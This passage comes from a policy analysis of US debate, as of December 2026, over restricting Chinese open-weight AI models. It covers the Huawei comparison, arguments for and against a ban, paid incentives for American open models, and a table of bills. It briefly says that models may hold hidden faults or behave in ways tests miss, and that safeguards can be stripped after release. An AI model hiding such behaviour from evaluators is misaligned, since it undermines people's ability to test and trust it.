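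Supporters of tough restrictions often compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and good, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. Sharma writes that the approved costs reached $4.98 billion and that the work is still unfinished. The House committee makes the same comparison in its report. It finds that Chinese open models are already widely used in the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track, and that their behaviour and security may differ in ways ordinary tests don't detect.

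Sharma thinks the comparison fails for the files themselves, because a supplier can't switch off downloaded weights as it might switch off a network. Dependence comes from the next model, and from the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that build up around a family of models. A ban on downloads wouldn't end that dependence in other countries. Sharma also doubts that a true download ban would be lawful. Free speech law is a likely obstacle, since a US appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code. It is unclear whether courts would treat weights the same way.

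#### Lambert and Xu's objection

Lambert and Xu (2026) argued against a ban in the opinion piece *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* on 19 June, a week after the action against Anthropic and before Kimi K3 existed. They say open source has supported education, innovation and competition for more than three decades, and that open models are now the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI for start-ups, universities and businesses. American companies in coding and law already build products on open models, some of them Chinese. Lambert and Xu argue that if the United States restricted open models, the rest of the world would adopt China's anyway, so they want more support for American open models instead.

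Lambert and Xu's best point is about the rest of the world, and the June events support it. They are less convincing on safety. They argue that transparency makes open models more secure because many people can find and fix faults, and quote the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". That applies to the software that runs a model, but nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights. Open release also lets more people retrain a model, whether to improve its behaviour or to cause harm. Lambert and Xu do accept that the security of open models near the frontier needs watching.

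A ban could keep Chinese models out of American banks, hospitals and software companies, which might be sensible to limit dependence on them or exposure to hidden faults. But as Amodei argued in July, it would not stop criminals or foreign attackers from using them. Just Security made a related argument against export controls on open models, which it expected to be easy to get around and to disrupt innovation.

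Companies that opposed a ban, including those that signed the industry's July letter, also had commercial reasons. Forlini suggests, for example, that OpenAI may have feared a ban would set a precedent for the government deciding which models a company can offer.

#### Paying for American alternatives

Incentives, Schneier and Waldo's other tool, have become a popular alternative to a ban. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the government promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, to be paid only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin also wants agencies to favour secure American open models when purchasing, and suggests that developers of closed models sell the right to distil them.

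Hedlin's plan would give the government influence over safeguards without a ban, because a developer that wanted the money would have to meet the standard. It might also draw legitimate users away from less safe models. But attackers would still choose whichever model suited them, and a programme that produced a stronger American open model with removable safeguards could help them. The plan therefore depends on research into safeguards that survive release, which is still at an early stage.

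### Bills in Congress in December 2026

Most of the bills that name Chinese models deal with the government's own use of them. The broadest is section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. Zhou reports that it would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. Covering derived models would close a loophole, but it would be hard to enforce, because a supplier may not know where its model came from and researchers have no reliable way to trace an altered copy.

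Proposals that could affect American developers' releases are less advanced. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill for the most capable models. The bill would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws, which might include SB 53. The government would have to block an American open-weight model before publication for this power to have much effect.

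The table gives the last reported step for each measure as of 8 December 2026.

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence bill for fiscal 2027, section 1651 of the Senate version | Bar the Pentagon from using models by ten Chinese developers, and models derived from them | Negotiators published a combined text of the whole bill on 8 December |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |
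| No Adversarial AI Act | List AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and restrict federal use of it | Introduced in June 2025 |
| Moolenaar and Gottheimer's cloud bill | Help cloud companies flag and report suspicious use of advanced chips | Announced in June 2026 |
| Bill on American open-source models | Promote their adoption and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Advanced in Congress by early September 2026 |
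| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe releases | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| Bipartisan House framework | Set federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Require permits to work on advanced AI | Introduced, and gaining support in November |

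The defence bill has the best chance, since Congress passes one every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says the December text draws on the version it approved in June and the one the House passed in July. Provisions from one chamber often change or disappear in negotiations between the two, and both chambers still have to vote on the result.

The other bills have little time left, because any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will have a majority in the next Congress, and some of them want to begin with a pause on advanced AI development. A pause would apply to American companies, so its effect on open weights would depend largely on whether China agreed to something similar or used its new export controls to keep Chinese models in the country.
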